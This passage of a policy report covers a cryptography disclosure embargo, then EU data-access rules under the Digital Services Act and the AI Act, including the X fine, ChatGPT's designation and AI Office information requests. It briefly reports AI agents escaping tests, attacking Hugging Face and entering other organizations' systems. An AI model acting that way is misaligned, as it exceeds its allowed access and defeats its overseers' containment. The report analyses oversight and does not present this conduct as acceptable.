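The cryptography findings don't fit this procedure well. No single maker can fix a weakness in mathematics that thousands of products rely on. Each organization has to find where it uses the old methods and replace them, and some equipment will be difficult to update. Even counting from the public warning of 2 December, a 90-day limit would expire on 2 March 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, starting with the critical ones. Few hospitals or town councils will be as quick.

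An embargo of more than 90 days therefore seems justified, but the joint statement gives no date or condition for ending it. The parties could tie publication to progress in replacing the old methods, and have someone outside the companies and the NSA review the embargo every few months. Otherwise it may last simply because nobody has to justify continuing it.

Announcing that a secret weakness exists also makes it easier for others to find. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, announced a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into addresses, and planned to withhold the details for about a month while people installed the fix. Other experts worked them out within two weeks. The recent weaknesses may be far harder to rediscover, but people now have AI models to help them look. The government still had to warn people, because organizations won't pay to replace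 encryption if they don't know there is a problem.

The withheld details may matter less to most policymakers here than they did in METR's assessment of Anthropic. A minister who reads the warning can tell agencies to move to the new standards without knowing how an attack works. But the minister can't judge how much disruption is worth accepting to finish in one year instead of five. As with the virology test, a published opinion from a few trusted outside experts would help.

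### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

On 4 December, Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argued that researchers should keep looking for dangerous findings and disclose them carefully (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Cryptography becomes trustworthy when capable people try to break it and fail. Nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so if American firms paused, other people would still be free to find the same weaknesses first.

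Recent events support the second point. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third could plausibly do the same. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

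The best argument for the pause concerns theft more than independent discovery. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. If a company never completes an attack, nobody can steal it. Careful disclosure doesn't fully remove the risk of theft, because it only controls what the company releases. Better security would help, and both companies say they have tightened theirs, but outsiders can't check how well it works.

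A pause could also keep the best American models from testing the new encryption standards that governments are telling everyone to adopt. Organizations would then spend a great deal of money on replacements that had not been tested against some of the most powerful tools. A narrower restriction could stop companies from turning a known weakness into a working attack while letting them continue to test the replacements.

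According to Reuters' sources, the NSA had sent AI companies proposals for broader rules that would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users could do, and let the agency see any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers feared that the US government would classify their work and then forbid them to see it.

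Giving the NSA a first look would especially disadvantage other governments. The joint statement says the companies reported their findings to the US government and mentions no other government. Under the proposed rule, the NSA would learn of a weakness in the encryption protecting a German ministry before the ministry did, and could use the delay to read the ministry's messages. So far the NSA has publicly urged people to replace vulnerable encryption faster, which would remove such opportunities. But an allied government that wanted to be sure its communications were secure would have to find the weakness itself or persuade the US government to share it.

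## European data mandates: the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

In most of the cases so far, outsiders saw company evidence because the company agreed to show it. Two European Union laws make some access compulsory. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, lets independent researchers obtain data from the largest services. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. Researchers who use the DSA to get internal data must publish their results, while the AI Office must keep most of what it receives confidential.

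### Who can ask for data under Article 40

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates each one individually and had designated 28 by the end of August 2026, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, from the law firm Slaughter and May.

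Researchers who want data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts, apply directly to the company under Article 40(12), in effect since 2023. For internal data they have to become "vetted researchers" under Article 40(4). Ireland's media regulator summarizes the conditions in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Applicants must show that:

- they belong to a research organization
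- they are independent of commercial interests
- they have disclosed who funds the work
- they can keep the data secure and confidential
- they need the data for the period requested, and the request is proportionate
- the research will help people understand systemic risks in the EU or measures against them
- they will publish the results free of charge

Systemic risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children or mental well-being. Applicants can live outside the EU. Universities and nonprofit research groups can apply, but a consultancy working for a ministry would probably fail the test of commercial independence.

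The data can reveal much more than a company normally publishes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples such as records of what each user saw, changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries a feature on some users before releasing it. For a chatbot, such a test might show whether a friendlier tone kept people talking longer.

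Companies have to publish catalogues of their data so that researchers know what to request, but the catalogues don't have to be complete. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, describes the catalogues as underdeveloped and superficial. Researchers still have to guess at much of the data a company holds.

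### How an application proceeds

The delegated act came into force on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. They may apply to the coordinator in their own country, but only the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base can approve the request. This is often Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

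| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for changes to the data request | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Company and coordinator | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Company and coordinator | Up to 40 working days |

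If a company uses every step, the process can take about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months, without any extension or court case.

Once the coordinator approves an application, it sends the company a formal request that sets the date and conditions of access. The company can ask for changes only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. Under the delegated act, commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. The company pays for any mediation, which cannot bind the coordinator.

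A public body therefore decides how much protection a trade secret needs. No public body played this role for METR when Anthropic redacted its assessment, or for the three groups in Anthropic's usage-data pilot.

### Requests for internal data so far

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were among the first to apply, on the day the portal opened. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes their request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, and internal data such as reported content and moderation guidelines. The Irish coordinator refused the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions.

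Some of the failures involved paperwork. The applicants worked full-time at two Dutch universities but did not prove it, because their documents were in a language the Irish coordinator doesn't accept. They had assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply because they had applied in the Netherlands, but the Dutch coordinator's opinion was only advisory. Other problems were more substantial, including weak evidence of data security and too little justification for the data and period requested. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the result.

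Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and accept that research into Europe's most sensitive problems should face a heavy burden of proof. But even if the coordinator had approved access that day, the data would have arrived about 15 months after the election.

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought social media data, and AI features were among the main subjects. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Bruns recorded that coordinators had still not approved any applications.

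One account conflicts with this. On 4 September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. AlgorithmWatch itself describes requesting data, in the first week of the new rules, on how many people still visit websites after a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken the request for an approval. If the September statement they contradict is right, no study based on vetted access could have appeared in the first ten months.

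### Public data and the fine against X

The public-data route has produced more evidence, and the Commission has shown that it will punish companies that block this route. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers, and €40 million of the fine was for the treatment of researchers.

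*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes what the Commission found in X's internal documents. For five months after the data-access duty began, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled the requests part-time, and X steered rejected applicants towards paid access. For $5,000 a month, anyone could buy data equivalent to what X offered researchers, which makes it hard to argue that the data were too sensitive to share.

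The Commission decided that a company cannot reject applicants for public data because they lack a university post or live outside the EU. It also found that X could not use its contract terms to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public pages. This protection is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted for people who test AI models, but it applies only to public data on designated services.

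Outsiders learned these details through the US Congress. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) is marked "sensitive," with instructions to encrypt the document and shred copies. The Commission must eventually publish a version, but the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the text by subpoena and released it in January 2026, presenting it as evidence of European censorship. European researchers could then read how the Commission interpreted their rights.

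X appealed in February. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to give researchers free access, process applications faster and change its terms on scraping, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national coordinators had judged the plan insufficient. X has until January 2027 to carry it out, more than three years after the duty began, and an outside auditor will then check the changes. Enforcement seems to have worked, but too slowly to help anyone who needed the data for the 2024 elections.

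### Posts that research access leaves out

An approved application doesn't guarantee complete data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe an audit of the research interfaces that Meta and TikTok offer for public data. They ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections and recorded every post the apps delivered and its attached technical information. They then requested the same posts through the research interfaces.

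On Instagram, a minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts the accounts had seen. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate for political posts was about twice as high. Many of the inaccessible posts had broken TikTok's rules, and some had received millions of views before they became inaccessible. TikTok's research interface supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that TikTok's website sends to a browser.

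The missing fields across the two services include moderation decisions and labels for AI-generated content. A researcher counting fake campaign videos through the official interface could therefore miss the videos a company had removed and the labels on those that remained. The exact percentages may not apply to everyone, because a test account's feed may differ from an ordinary voter's. But the comparison shows large gaps, which Bekavac and Palmieri could find only because they had collected the posts independently.

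Approval rates are a poor measure of openness. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of requests for public data while TikTok approved about three quarters, but the researchers TikTok approved may still lack the posts they need.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the only category in the DSA that came close to fitting it. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU. No other chatbot had been designated before (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Google's AI Overviews fall under the earlier designation of Google Search, but Claude and other standalone chatbots were still outside Article 40 at that point.

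OpenAI's new duties begin in January 2027. A vetted researcher will then be able to ask how ChatGPT chooses its news sources. It's less clear whether they can ask about conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation does not separate search from chat, and that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

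This uncertainty affects the question about self-harm that nobody could answer from open chat collections. Harm to mental well-being is a recognized systemic risk, and only OpenAI can connect conversations to accounts. If the Digital Services Act covers the chat function, an outside team could apply in early January 2027 to run its own classifier over OpenAI's records. It could expect a decision around the end of April. If OpenAI contested the request at every step, the team could expect data around the end of August.

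The right to public data may be less useful for studying chatbots than for studying social networks. Everyone can see a post on X, but ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user. If the answers to a researcher's own questions count as public, the reasoning in the X decision suggests that OpenAI can't use its terms to stop eligible researchers from collecting them automatically. If they don't count, little on ChatGPT is public apart from conversations that users choose to share.

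### What developers must give the AI Office

The AI Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based and however many people use their products. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a company has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, a tenth of California's threshold.

Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office. The Act leaves most of the detail to the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show another way that it meets them.

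Under the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office a safety framework. By the time it releases a model, it must also provide a model report, which explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and includes its test results and any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office gets the unredacted text, whereas the private version of Anthropic's August risk report reached METR but not the public.

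Signatories also have to arrange outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Because the Code requires only "appropriate" access, a regulator who receives a favourable outside report may still need to find out how long the evaluators had access to the model.

The Code's deadlines for serious incidents run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

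| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Hugging Face breach fits this list more easily than California's definition, because the list includes serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents by 20 July, so a first report would have been due by 25 July if the reporting duty covered a model still in testing, which lawyers dispute.

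### Powers, fines and confidentiality

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a company complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test a model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint independent experts to help. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, covers the means of access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

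A company that withholds information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

These powers would have been useful in the Hugging Face investigation. If the Act covers the main model, the AI Office could ask for records from before the period that OpenAI set and run its own tests on the model.

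Little of the resulting evidence has to become public. Officials and their experts must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. Developers must publish a summary of their training content. Signatories of the Code also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish incident reports or answers to the AI Office's questions.

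The Commission's record under the DSA suggests that it will voluntarily disclose little of the evidence it collects. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* reports that the Commission presumes evidence from DSA investigations should stay undisclosed, including companies' answers to information requests. If the Commission treats AI Act cases the same way, legislators may learn nothing until it fines a company or closes a case.

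### The first information requests

Within ten weeks of gaining its powers, the AI Office had sent information requests to developers of the world's most advanced models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, disclosed the requests on 9 October. The Office asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't escape.

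Virkkunen did not name the companies. Euronews reported on 14 October that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the Commission was investigating the Hugging Face attack and a separate case in which an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three organizations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

The security questions cover a subject that OpenAI had excluded from the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI answered fully, the AI Office may now know more about the company's safeguards than any other outside body. OpenAI's answers aren't public, and the October reports describe no finding that either company broke the law.

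The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientific advisers. Its members told Virkkunen that leading developers were building more powerful models with inadequate security, and worried that many incidents might go unreported, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Such warnings can draw on non-public evidence, but outsiders can't tell how much of this one did.

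### Whether the Act reaches models inside a company

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal argument against these investigations. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies are still using for research, development or prototyping, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. The internal research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack seems to fall under that exclusion.

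Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent had escaped from a test. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the attack had effects there.

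The comparison explains why a government would want the power, but Scannell's reading fits the text better. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to others, and a company that loses control of a model hasn't supplied it to anyone. The Commission has a stronger case with models already on sale, because the Act requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. It could ask how OpenAI tested and contained a model that Europeans can now buy. On this reading, the Commission's power still wouldn't extend to a model that OpenAI never sells.

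A company might also let its staff use a finished model for months to write software or design the next model, without offering it to customers, and it would be hard to call all of that testing. Under an explanatory passage in the Act, the duties should not apply to a developer's own model if the use is purely internal, is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A company whose internal model writes much of the code for its commercial products would have some difficulty showing that the model is not essential to them. But the passage isn't binding, and no European court appears to have ruled on the question.

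The AI Office would also face the circular problem that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identified, because it may need information from the company to show that the Act covers an internal model. METR's findings at Anthropic make this more serious, since the models that help most with research may be ones that nobody outside the company has bought.

Companies may answer the AI Office's questions even if its authority to ask is disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU and will need to deal with the AI Office about those models whatever a court decides. A company might also prefer answering privately to arguing in public that nobody in Europe may ask how it contains its agents.

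### What each law has produced

| Access route | Who gets the evidence | Result by autumn 2026 | What others can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, internal data | Vetted researchers | No approvals reported by mid-September | The results of any completed study |
| DSA, public data | Researchers who apply or scrape | Studies of social media and a decision against X | Published studies, often without the raw data |
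| AI Act | The AI Office and its experts | Information requests to several developers | Training summaries and some safety summaries |

The AI Act is already more useful than the DSA to officials at the AI Office. The office obtained documents, judged them inadequate and asked for more in less time than a single DSA application may take. Members of the European Parliament and officials in Brazil have gained almost nothing from those requests. The Act also didn't help the EU's cybersecurity agency get access to Claude Mythos 5, which the agency had to negotiate for.

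Article 40 is set to provide less evidence but make it more widely available, because vetted researchers have to publish their results. By mid-September it appeared to have produced no evidence from any company's internal records. Researchers could already ask about AI features on designated services, as AlgorithmWatch did with Google's AI Overviews, but they can't use Article 40 to request OpenAI's records until January 2027. It is too early to judge how well the law works for chatbots, but the record so far suggests that the first results about ChatGPT may take a long time.

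Even when researchers get vetted access, other people will be unable to check some of their work. Goanta and Iamnitchi note that the contracts will stop researchers from sharing the data with anyone outside the team, including a journal's peer reviewers. Coordinators could arrange for a second team to run the same analysis in the same secure environment. Otherwise, a minister who receives an independent study will have to trust the researchers' handling of the data, much as readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR.

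### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

While the delegated act was being drafted, platforms objected that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. According to Bruns, some of the same platforms regularly sell such data to customers. This is a good answer to the objection for public posts, but a much weaker one for private chats. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT conversations, and a person who asked ChatGPT about an illness did not expect a university to read the exchange.

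The delegated act offers strong protection for such cases. A coordinator can require researchers to work in a secure environment that the data can't leave. The environment's operator must give each researcher a separate login, limit access to the approved data and keep records of what researchers do. Coordinators can also consult privacy regulators before setting the conditions. Ireland's coordinator can withdraw access at any time, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. For conversations about health or self-harm, it would also be sensible to require that software read the chats and people see only totals, although this would make wrong categories hard to spot, as happened in Anthropic's pilot.

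Trade secrets are a stronger objection to the AI Act than to the Digital Services Act, because the AI Office can ask for source code and training methods. Leaking these could help competitors far more than releasing old social media posts would. Confidentiality rules reduce this danger, and Charnock and colleagues suggest measures that other industries use for inspections, such as screening staff, keeping documents in a supervised room and logging every file an inspector opens. With these measures, a company can disclose information to a regulator and still keep it from competitors, as Liam Byrne argued when he asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report.

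Applying for data under the DSA takes a lot of work. An applicant may need help from their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff, and a project that involves two universities needs a contract between them. A study of several platforms requires a separate application for each one. Well-funded universities can manage this much more easily than small ones, so the research that reaches policymakers may reflect the questions of a few institutions. GESIS has begun to advise applicants, and Coimisiún na Meán encourages EU researchers to apply through their own country's coordinator, which spreads the first stage of the work among the coordinators.

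Under the AI Act, developers bear more of the burden. Outside evaluation takes engineers away from preparing a release, and a longer evaluation can delay it. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies appoint one person to deal with evaluators and that the industry adopt common standards, so that the two sides don't negotiate every arrangement from scratch. That would help a company with hundreds of engineers more than a small developer whose model has just crossed the computing threshold. The AI Office could reduce the burden on smaller developers by asking for less when a new model differs little from one it has already examined.
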